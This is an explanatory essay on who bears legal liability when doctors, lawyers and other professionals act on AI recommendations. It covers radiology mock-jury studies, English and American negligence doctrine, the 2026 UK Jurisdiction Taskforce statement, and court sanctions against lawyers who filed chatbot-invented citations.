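# Who answers when a person acts on AI advice and the decision goes wrong: liability, oversight rules and professional standards

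## How a decision made with AI advice can fail, and how law assigns responsibility

Liability for AI-assisted decisions is about who must answer when a person acts after seeing an AI system's recommendation and someone is harmed. The recommendation may be a flag on a scan, a credit score or a draft legal argument, and a person can accept or reject it before anything happens. Radiologists, loan officers, lawyers and civil servants increasingly work this way, mostly under legal rules that are older than the technology. Those rules are in dispute. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that doctors were seeking legal protection from errors that begin with the software.

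Most malpractice claims settle in private or take years to litigate, so researchers often work with invented cases. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes one that contains most of the difficulties, written by a team from Brown University, Seton Hall and Penn State for an experiment with mock jurors. A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms, possibly from a stroke. The drug t-PA dissolves clots, which helps if a clot is blocking an artery but is dangerous if a vessel is bleeding. The patient therefore has a CT scan of the brain to find the cause before treatment. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist looks at the images, disagrees, and reports no bleeding. The patient receives t-PA, which makes the hemorrhage worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce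 Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The brain damage is irreversible, and the patient sues the radiologist.

According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team chose radiology because AI has advanced further there than in other parts of medicine. The scenario is ordinary. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a national practice whose radiologists routinely read head scans with a commercial bleed detector that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared.

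### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

An AI recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can accept or reject it. For a suspected brain bleed the four combinations look like this:

| | The radiologist accepts the output | The radiologist rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | The bleed goes into the report and the patient does not get t-PA. | *Under-reliance.* The radiologist overrules a correct flag and misses the bleed, as in the scan case. |
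| **The output is wrong** | *Over-reliance.* The system finds nothing and the radiologist agrees, missing a real bleed. Or the system flags a clean scan and a patient with a clot goes without t-PA. | The radiologist catches the system's mistake. |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that about half used this scheme. Roughly as many used a stricter one, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the stricter definition, under which over-reliance occurs only when someone starts with the correct answer, receives wrong advice and switches to it. If the person's first judgment already matched the advice, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. For example, a radiologist who had already missed a bleed when a faulty system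 missed it too may not have relied on the system at all, and a patient who blames the software in court will struggle to show that it changed anything.

The mock-jury experiment used two versions of the scan case that differ on this point. In one, the radiologist reads the scan once, with the AI result available. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI result and then with it, which leaves a record of the unaided opinion. The table labels both versions under-reliance.

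Neither label is a finding of fault. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways to grade a person's reliance on AI advice. Accepting the advice was appropriate by outcome if it turned out to be right, and appropriate by strategy if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In the paper's example, the person has been right 60% of the time and the AI system 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the system, and the system happens to be wrong, the reliance was inappropriate by outcome, though hardly anyone would call the choice foolish. Negligence law is closer to the strategy standard, since it judges conduct by what a reasonable person would have done at the time. But the bad outcome is already known at trial, which makes the two standards easy to confuse.

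*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) also argues that over-reliance is the worse error. A community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the system has at worst added nothing, while a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This seems right when the comparison is with having no tool. It is less reassuring in the scan case, where falling back on ordinary care meant a missed bleed and the tool's whole purpose was to catch what the radiologist did not.

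### User, deployer and developer

The radiologist is the user, the person who receives the recommendation and makes the decision. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The company that makes or sells the system is the developer. (The EU's AI Act has "provider" for this last role.)

The user controls the final reading and knows things about this patient that the software may not. But the user often doesn't know what data the developer trained the tool on, which patients it handles badly, or how often its flags are false. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, points out that a user may reasonably be unaware of such limits, even though they ought to change how far the user trusts the output.

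The deployer chooses the tool, trains the staff and decides when they see its output. At the hospital in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, trainee and senior radiologists on the day and late shifts saw the AI results at once. After midnight, trainees wrote their preliminary reports without the results, and a senior radiologist brought them in the next morning. A correct AI flag therefore could not have helped a trainee reading a scan during those hours. If a patient had been harmed then, this arrangement, which no individual reader controlled, would have been part of the explanation.

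The developer, often several companies, selects the data, tests the system and writes the warnings. In the Law Commission's example of a diagnostic tool, a healthcare provider hires a contractor, the contractor adapts another firm's general-purpose model, a data specialist prepares the medical examples, and someone else writes the surrounding software. The provider can stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design. The data specialist may have shaped the output more than anyone else, despite having no contact with patients. Even the companies that build a system may not know its flaws, because bias in the data can go undetected even in full testing.

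### The legal tools

People harmed by a professional's mistake usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate with money. A radiologist clearly owes the patient a duty, and brain damage is clearly that kind of harm, so the scan case would depend on breach and causation.

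Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law requires of a person in that role. English courts apply the Bolam test to doctors. A doctor meets the standard if a responsible body of professional opinion, capable of withstanding logical analysis, supports what the doctor did. In its commentary *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects the test to stay central when AI is involved. On causation, the patient must show what would probably have happened with careful treatment. If the bleed would have done the same damage without t-PA, the radiologist is not liable for that damage, even if the reading was careless.

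Under strict liability, which mostly concerns defective products, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the Law Commission, one purpose of the European and UK regime is to place responsibility on those in a supply chain who can best reduce the harm and insure against it. Several countries have not settled whether software counts as a product.

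Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This requires a negligent employee, so a hospital is not vicariously liable if its radiologist acted reasonably. The rule also does not cover every doctor, because many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors. A non-delegable duty is stronger because its holder remains liable for how the duty is performed, whoever or whatever performs it. Clyde & Co gives the example of a National Health Service trust, which would be unlikely to escape liability to a patient by arguing that its diagnostic tool was defective.

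Professional discipline does not require an injured claimant. A regulator or professional body can reprimand a member, impose conditions or take away the right to practise, mainly to protect the public and the profession's standards. According to the Law Commission, a lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented will almost certainly breach professional rules, may also be liable in negligence and may even be in contempt of court. Criminal law punishes, and criminal liability is harder to establish. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and, for most offences, must show a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when the person believed the AI's advice.

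All of these apply to something a person has already done. Regulation in advance places duties on those who make, sell or use a system. FDA clearance of a bleed detector is one example. The EU's AI Act is broader, and its duties vary by type of system. They include human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop the system. An authority can act against a company that breaks such rules before anyone is hurt, but a hospital's full compliance does not pay for a brain-damaged patient's care.

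Negligence and strict liability exist mainly to compensate victims, but they also deter, because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to avoid it. Deterrence works only on someone who could have acted differently, while compensation requires only someone who can pay. Much of the disagreement over liability for AI advice comes from people ranking these two aims differently.

### Where AI advice strains the tools

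In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a Legal Statement on how existing law handles harm from AI. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concludes that the established rules can largely cope and that England needs no special liability regime. It also identifies three features of AI that make it uncertain how the law applies: an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning, and the user's limited control over the output. The Law Gazette reported its warning that "liability gaps" may still emerge where claimants cannot prove causation.

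The opacity of AI software is first a problem of evidence. A lawyer can ask a radiologist in court why she saw no bleed, but nobody, including the software's makers, can be confident of explaining correctly why the software missed it. The technical details that might help an expert are often trade secrets. The Law Commission cites *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a court sentenced a man partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, in part because the score had not been the only factor. That reasoning relies on a human having made the decision, but leaves it largely unclear how much the score influenced him.

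Responsibility can also be hard to assign because several parties contribute to a decision. Suppose the AI system had wrongly cleared the scan and the radiologist had agreed after a careful look. The radiologist can say that relying on a well-tested tool was reasonable, the hospital that it bought an approved product and trained its staff, and the developer that it tested the system thoroughly. All three may be telling the truth. Clyde & Co expects a negligence claim against the clinician to fail in such a case, leaving the patient to seek a claim against the developer or supplier. The Law Commission cautions that plenty of harm goes uncompensated even when no AI is involved, so a liability gap is a reason for reform only if it defeats the purposes of liability.

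The third strain is the least familiar. Malpractice law developed around professionals who knew more than anyone or anything else they could consult, but there is now evidence that software is more accurate at some diagnostic tasks. The Law Commission asks when a doctor may overrule a system that diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, but does not answer. The taskforce's statement suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use an effective tool. Yet the same body of law expects professionals to check the tool's output, even though they may be less accurate than the tool and prone to automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported research suggesting that disagreeing with the software raises a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice suit. Grayson Baird, one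 of the scan experiment's researchers, told Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

### The competing answers

One view is that the professional who decides should answer for the harm. The radiologist had the last chance to prevent it, holds a licence because of skills the patient lacks, and was free to look again. This is close to present practice in the United States. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals there bear the liability. The 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups held by Gerke's team generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs.

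Others would hold the organisation responsible. The hospital chose the tool, set the workload and the order of reading, and can see a pattern of errors across thousands of scans that no single radiologist would notice. It can also buy insurance. A third group would hold the developer responsible, arguing that a flaw in the model recurs wherever customers install it and that only the developer can remove it from the model. Some would focus mainly on regulating human oversight beforehand, since compensation does not undo a brain injury.

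These positions can be combined. A patient may sue a hospital, for example, which may then recover money from the supplier through a contract or a claim for contribution. But the positions rest on different beliefs about facts. Holding the professional responsible, or requiring a human overseer, does much more good if people can catch an AI system's errors. Any rule based on fault needs a workable way to tell careless reliance from reasonable reliance, and to establish whether the reliance caused the harm. It also depends on how jurors and expert witnesses treat a doctor who followed the software or overrode it. Aviation, driving and banking have longer experience of people supervising automation, but how far that experience applies to radiology is debatable. How liability affects behaviour is also disputed. A radiologist who fears blame for disagreeing with the software may order unnecessary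 scans, one who expects no blame may stop looking closely, and a developer who never pays damages has less reason to find flaws.

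## The view that the professional who decides should answer

A patient with a suspected stroke can't check a radiologist's reading, so he relies on her licence. She can also look up his history and phone the doctor who examined him, while the software may have only the images, and she can refuse its advice. An AI recommendation affects the patient only if someone acts on it, much like a textbook or a colleague's opinion. A doctor who makes an obvious mistake by following a textbook usually can't shift the blame to the publisher, and supporters of this view see no reason to treat software differently.

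Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives a further reason, which is that someone has to be able to justify the decision to others in terms they can understand. This would hold even if the software were more accurate than the doctor. AI may change what the doctor's judgment draws on, but Berz thinks giving reasons remains the doctor's job.

Under this view, the professional answers for a bad result only if she fell below the standard of care. That standard depends on the task, the circumstances and the state of the art, so courts could apply it today to software that detects bleeding and in ten years to a quite different system, without waiting for new legislation.

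### The UK Legal Statement

The fullest account of how English law would do this is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of 7 July 2026. Six barristers drafted it with the help of eight outside experts, and the taskforce consulted on a draft in January and February. The statement is not law, and according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), it carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice and should not be applied to particular cases. But few AI liability cases have reached the courts, and English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out, so a judge facing the first contested case will probably read this one closely.

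Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* is narrower in scope than its title suggests. Its stated exclusions include data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. NHS hospitals appear in its examples, but it offers little guidance for a benefits officer who acts on a risk score.

The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", without reference to any particular technique. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable, and an employer cannot be vicariously liable for it as it would be for an employee. Responsibility has to fall on a person or a company. Yet the taskforce also describes AI as a tool like any other when it discusses professionals, which seems inconsistent with calling it autonomous. It answers that autonomy often has no bearing on what caused the loss. For example, if a solicitor files an AI-written document without reading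 it, the program's unpredictability hardly matters.

The argument against a special liability regime is that existing legal principles can already deal with harms involving AI. Parties to a contract can allocate the risk themselves, and Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, note that a contract might name the system to be used or set an accuracy threshold. Where there is no contract, courts applying negligence law examine how people behaved, and the taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why they could not do so when AI is involved (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce accepts that the opacity of AI can make causes hard to prove, but considers this no worse than the problems courts already face in other fields. Lawyers are nervous because few cases have been decided, but the taskforce distinguishes this perceived uncertainty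 from actual uncertainty, since the principles for deciding such cases already exist.

The taskforce's analysis is persuasive as a description of the law. It is weaker support for the view that professionals *ought* to answer, because the taskforce set out to explain existing law and proposed no reforms. The taskforce also exists partly to promote English law to technology businesses, so finding that law inadequate would have been awkward. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but nobody has yet tested it in a hard case.

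### What reasonable care with an AI tool involves

A court deciding whether a professional was careless would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable practitioner should have done and consider any guidance from regulators. Clyde & Co quotes the taskforce as saying that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A solicitor who uses a chatbot to tidy an internal memo may therefore have to do much less checking than one who uses it to find precedents for a hearing.

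The taskforce gives examples of conduct that would probably count as negligent, some of which concern the choice of tool. A professional should look into an AI system before using it for clients, especially if the system is new or the supplier untested, and should check that testing has shown it suits the task. The professional must also understand the system well enough to explain broadly how it works. Clyde & Co expects poor understanding of the tool to support an argument that the user *could not* have used it with reasonable care.

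A lawyer is also likely to breach her duty if she has AI assess a claim's prospects without telling the client, or puts privileged material into an insecure system. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that disclosing the use of AI does not excuse using it carelessly. Oversight failures range from sending out a single answer unread to ignoring the general risk that a system is biased.

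This list suits a solicitor who picks her own software better than a hospital radiologist, who usually works with whatever the hospital has bought. Clyde & Co therefore gives NHS trusts the job of choosing appropriate tools and training staff, and leaves the radiologist to know the tool's limits and check its results. It is hard to say how much checking is enough, because repeating the whole task every time would cancel the time the tool saves, while a glance would add little protection. The taskforce leaves the question to expert evidence, so the first few defendants will learn only in court whether they checked enough.

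In the meantime, the advice is to keep records. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot write down why they used it, what they asked, how the answer fitted the patient and why they agreed with it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* relays similar advice from Sokol, a writer on professional ethics, who wants doctors to be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it. Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in the harm. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had also received referrals about misuse of AI.

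### Bolam, Bolitho and the scan case

English courts would judge those claims by the Bolam test, which rests on two older cases. The patient in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether these precautions were wise. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted their practice.

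On its own, that rule might let a profession excuse any bad habit that enough of its members shared. The House of Lords addressed this problem in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed and his heart stopped, and the case depended on whether competent doctors would have intubated him beforehand. The claim failed because the Lords accepted the expert opinion against intubation as reasonable. But they also held that a defendant can be negligent despite professional support if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (extract in isurv, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*).

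Under these cases, a judge first asks whether a responsible body of practitioners in the specialty would have accepted what the defendant did. If not, the defendant breached the duty of care. If so, the judge asks whether those practitioners' opinion has a logical basis. Where the practice involves a balance of risks and benefits, the experts must have weighed them. Judges very rarely reject a competent expert's sincere view at this stage. Berz cites an exception, *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), in which the court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests when the chance of serious harm was small but the harm would have been grave.

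In the scan case, the radiologist overruled a correct AI flag and reported no bleeding. Her experts would have to testify that responsible radiologists could have reached the same conclusion from the same images, and whether they could do so would depend largely on how visible the bleed was. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes a useful comparison, *KJY v University College Hospital*, in which two radiologists missed an abnormality of the hips. The judge said that a competent radiologist should pick up even an incidental finding if it is clear enough. The radiologists did not need to make a definite diagnosis, because one of the images gave reason to suspect something was wrong. The court found that both had fallen outside the range of reasonable practice.

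If the bleed was that plain, the radiologist was negligent with or without the software. If it was faint, she would probably have had a good defence before AI, but the flag puts that defence in doubt. The experts now have to say whether responsible radiologists would dismiss a flag on a faint abnormality without looking again or asking a colleague. The logical-basis question looks dangerous for her, since t-PA can be disastrous for a bleeding patient and a second look takes minutes.

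A radiologist who overrules the tool has a respectable answer, though, if most of its flags are false. In Berz's breast screening example, 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women screened, 9 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 without it. Only 9 of the 98 positive results, or about 9%, are therefore correct. If a bleed detector performed like this, radiologists who overruled its flags would usually be right, and the delay from reconsidering every flag could harm a stroke patient with a clot. A flag's legal weight should depend on how often such flags prove correct in similar patients. A radiologist who knows that figure and has noted what she saw on the scan is in a much stronger position than one who simply disagreed.

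### Professional custom in the United States

American malpractice law also compares a doctor with other doctors, but its traditional benchmark is custom, or what practitioners in the field ordinarily do. Each side calls experts to testify about that custom, and a jury usually decides. A pure custom rule has no equivalent to an English judge's power under *Bolitho* to reject a common practice as illogical. The law varies by state, however, and many states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

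Berz notes that relying on custom makes cases more predictable and protects defendants from a judge's own prejudices about medicine. But it also means that a doctor who tries a new method risks liability whenever a patient is hurt, even if that method is better on average, while one who sticks to the old method is safe.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applied this reasoning to AI advice. Its influential prediction was that if doctors are liable only for departing from standard care, the AI recommendation makes little difference to their liability. The table shows how this applies when a patient has been harmed.

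| | The doctor gives standard care | The doctor departs from standard care |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI recommends standard care** | The doctor accepted the advice and has little to fear. | The doctor rejected the advice and is at risk. |
| **The AI recommends something unusual** | The doctor rejected the advice and has little to fear, even if it was right. | The doctor accepted the advice and is at risk, even if it was sound when given. |

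The bottom row is a problem because a system that outperforms doctors must sometimes disagree with them, for example by recommending a higher dose than usual. The system could do the most good in these cases, but in each one the law gives the doctor a reason to ignore it. According to Radiology Business, the authors concluded that the safest way to use AI was to confirm what doctors already do, and they worried that some patients would be worse off as a result.

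They expected this to change eventually. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment "well before" they held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Between the two changes, a doctor would be free to follow the system or ignore it.

All of this was deduced from legal doctrine, and it assumes that juries apply the doctrine as written. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that assumption with mock jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied legal systems in which court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability. Price and Cohen, who co-wrote the original analysis, have also moved away from focusing on the doctor. Their *Locating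 Liability for Medical AI* (2024) favours broad liability for hospitals.

The same pressure exists in England, but it should be milder. A doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation only has to show that a responsible group of colleagues would have agreed, even if most would not. But if the recommendation is entirely new, there may be no such group yet.

### Negligence by failing to use AI

The taskforce also concluded that a professional may be negligent for not using AI if a competent member of the profession would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's examples. One is a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost. Another is an auditor who does not use software that could pick out fraud when a business has too many similar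 transactions for people to review one by one. The third is a solicitor with a very large number of documents to review who never advises the client to consider AI-assisted review.

The reasoning is that AI is a tool, and using it can become part of ordinary competence, as has happened with other techniques that did not exist a generation ago. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's test, which compares the defendant with a reasonable professional of similar rank or specialism. A court would again look to professional guidance and to experts on what competent practitioners do.

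The auditor's case seems the easiest, because without software most transactions would realistically go unchecked. The solicitor only has to raise the possibility with the client. The radiologist's case is harder than it looks, because radiologists in large hospitals don't normally buy their own detection software. If the hospital never acquired the system, it seems odd to call the individual careless for working without it. The example works best for a radiologist who runs her own practice or leaves an available tool switched off. Hughes-Williams and Brain are likewise unsure how a standard that includes AI will develop when practitioners differ so much in resources and support.

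Some American writers go further. Stanford HAI (2024) suggested that failing to adopt new tools could itself eventually count as a harmful decision. Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law will require the use of a machine in certain areas of diagnosis once it is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians.

Berz disagrees, at least with the idea that better average performance is enough. The article concerns analytical systems that find patterns in medical data, and it accepts that some of them are very good. In one study Berz cites, which covered more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of AI models beat 85% of the doctors. Berz's objection is about what a doctor can reasonably know. To decide whether a precaution is worth taking, English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it and the social value of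 the activity. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula, under which a person is careless for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. English courts don't calculate this way, but Berz uses the formula to show where AI causes difficulty. No precaution removes all the risk, so for a diagnostic tool P has to be the *reduction* in the chance of a missed diagnosis. A doctor would need to know how often the tool errs in patients like hers and also how its errors compare with her own. Published test results may come from a different population, and a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat this one. B is uncertain too, since the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting such technology, 20 of them legally necessary.

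Berz therefore proposes further conditions that must be met before a doctor can be negligent for not using a tool. The tool must have regulatory approval. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, must have endorsed it, and the developer must have disclosed what data it used and where the tool performs poorly. The doctor should then normally use the tool or have a good reason not to, such as a patient unlike those it was designed for. General unease would not be a good enough reason. The doctor would have a duty to *follow* a particular output only if they could also find out in clinical terms why the system produced it. An image that highlights the suspicious region of a scan might be enough.

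This would spare doctors from evaluating software they lack the time and data to assess. It also addresses the danger that a tool may improve results overall while doing worse for a minority of patients who are underrepresented in its training data. The argument is less convincing where it requires proof that the tool was better than the particular doctor, because negligence law generally measures people against a competent member of their profession, as Berz explains early in the article. An exceptionally skilled radiologist could fairly say that she didn't need the tool, but a mediocre one should not be able to use uncertainty about her own ability as a defence.

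A rough estimate of P may be enough to decide when a second look is cheap and the possible injury is severe. Suppose a detector costs £10 a scan and is thought to prevent one injury worth £1 million in every 20,000 scans. The expected saving is £50 a scan. Even if the true benefit is only a quarter of that, or £12.50, it is still more than the cost.

The requirement that AI explain each output is also open to question. Doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work because trials have shown that they are effective. Berz replies that drug trials follow clear standards and AI testing does not yet, but that is an argument for better AI trials. If a detector had passed a large, well-run trial in the relevant patients, it is hard to see why a radiologist could ignore its flag merely because the software gave no reason. Until such trials are common, endorsement by NICE or a similar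 body seems the most workable trigger for a duty to use AI, and courts applying *Bolam* already consider such endorsement as evidence.

### When the professional was careful and the advice was wrong

The main objection to making the professional answer is that she often won't be liable. Berz describes a clinician who uses a tool for detecting neurological tumours early. It flags nothing, the clinician orders no further tests, and a brain tumour does irreversible damage before anyone finds it. If NICE had recommended the tool and the clinician used it as intended, relying on it was probably reasonable. She might still be negligent if the patient's symptoms suggested a tumour, or if the guidance warned that the tool missed tumours of this kind. Otherwise there is no breach of duty, and the patient has no claim against her. As the tools improve, reliance will more often be reasonable, and more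 of the remaining errors will leave patients without a claim against the clinician.

The taskforce replies that the patient should seek redress from someone else. A hospital's non-delegable duty would probably cover such a case. Mills & Reeve notes that the consultation draft did not discuss non-delegable duties, so the taskforce added this part of its answer later. A developer may also owe the patient a duty of care. Mandagere reports the drafters' example about scans, in which a developer could owe this duty if it knew or should have known that its software was likely to make errors that would harm patients and that radiologists would struggle to detect.

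For NHS patients this is a good answer. It is less help to someone whose careful adviser works alone, or whose claim depends on showing that a developer was careless. A negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted the error. Strict product liability would avoid that problem, but the taskforce thinks it unlikely to cover pure software. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the drafters also expect developers to face more liability as systems do more without human input. That does little to help a patient whose doctor approved the recommendation, because a human decision came between the software and the harm.

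Strict liability would make the professional answer in every case, but it would hold her liable even for errors that reasonable care would not have prevented. Neither the taskforce nor Berz proposes it. Where opacity makes it impractical to determine who was responsible, Berz would consider dividing liability in proportion to each party's contribution, or compensating patients in defined areas without proof of fault.

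## How courts and professional bodies treat lawyers and surveyors who rely on AI

Courts have decided few cases about doctors and AI, but they have dealt with hundreds of lawyers who relied on it. Usually, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, the chatbot invents some, and the lawyer files them without looking them up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 such cases worldwide. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly counts rulings in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the true number of bad filings must be higher. Most of these people were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

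These rulings are mainly about a lawyer's duty to the court, so nobody has to prove that a client lost money. The UK Legal Statement leaves it to expert evidence to establish how much checking of AI output is enough, but for citations the rulings settle the question by requiring lawyers to look up every one.

### Mata and Ayinde

The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers in a personal injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge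 whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin, the judge sanctioned the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the citations when they should have corrected the record, as well as for the original error.

England's leading case is *Ayinde v Haringey*, a challenge to a London council in which the claimant's lawyers cited five fake authorities. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. The High Court held a hearing on whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* reports that the case led to referrals to the lawyers' regulators and a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own conduct.

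In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court also said that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's work. The court said managing partners and heads of chambers must take "practical and effective measures", and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

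### Elden: real cases, wrong summaries

Looking up a citation can confirm that a case exists, but not that it has been described accurately. The First-tier Tribunal faced this problem in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026). Elden was appealing against tax bills that included about £189,000 of capital gains tax on a flat. His representatives, a regulated firm of chartered accountants, repeatedly missed deadlines, and the tax authority asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal. The firm opposed this in a written argument that cited five cases, with short summaries and no quotations.

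The judge checked three of them. *Atlantic Electronics* supposedly confirmed that delay alone is not enough for a strike-out, but it was about whether to admit evidence from two more witnesses in a VAT fraud appeal. *Leeds City Council* was about an application for costs that arrived four working days late. The summary of *Hok* described an application by the tax authority to strike out an appeal, but the keywords on the case's first page show that it concerned penalties for late payroll tax returns. The judge was confident that "no human being competent to summarise case law" could have written that summary.

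At the hearing the firm would neither confirm nor deny using AI, and argued that it didn't matter whether it had. After receiving a draft of the decision, it admitted using AI "to aid conciseness and consistency" but still defended the summaries. It later said that an editor rushing to meet a deadline had put the wrong case names on the text. The judge found this hard to follow, because the case that the editor had supposedly replaced with *Hok* did not involve the tax authority.

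The tribunal held that the lack of checking amounted to professional incompetence by any regulated person or firm involved. It treated the evasive answers about AI, along with the missed deadlines, as a failure to co-operate. The judge thought the conduct up to the hearing would have fully justified a strike-out, but refused one because Elden had attended in person and promised to do better. For the main hearing, Elden has to file the full text of every case cited, quote from it directly by paragraph number, and briefly explain what the case is about and why it matters. Anyone else who contributes must sign a statement listing the summaries and facts they have personally checked.

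Elden had left everything to his advisers and nearly lost his appeal as a result. If he had lost, professional discipline would not have compensated him, and he would have needed a negligence claim against the firm. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) describes such claims as a real possibility where professionals fail to supervise, verify or disclose their use of AI and a client suffers loss.

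### American rulings in 2026

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and couldn't explain how they got into the brief, but she denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. The court did not determine where the citations came from. It removed them and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify what they file whether or not they use AI.

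The Nebraska lawyer was at fault for filing cases she had not checked, regardless of who or what invented them. That makes the rule much easier to apply than any available in the scan case, where the two sides could argue at length about whether the software influenced the radiologist.

Sanctions elsewhere have been heavier. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance dispute over three filings with made-up citations and holdings. The attorney must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

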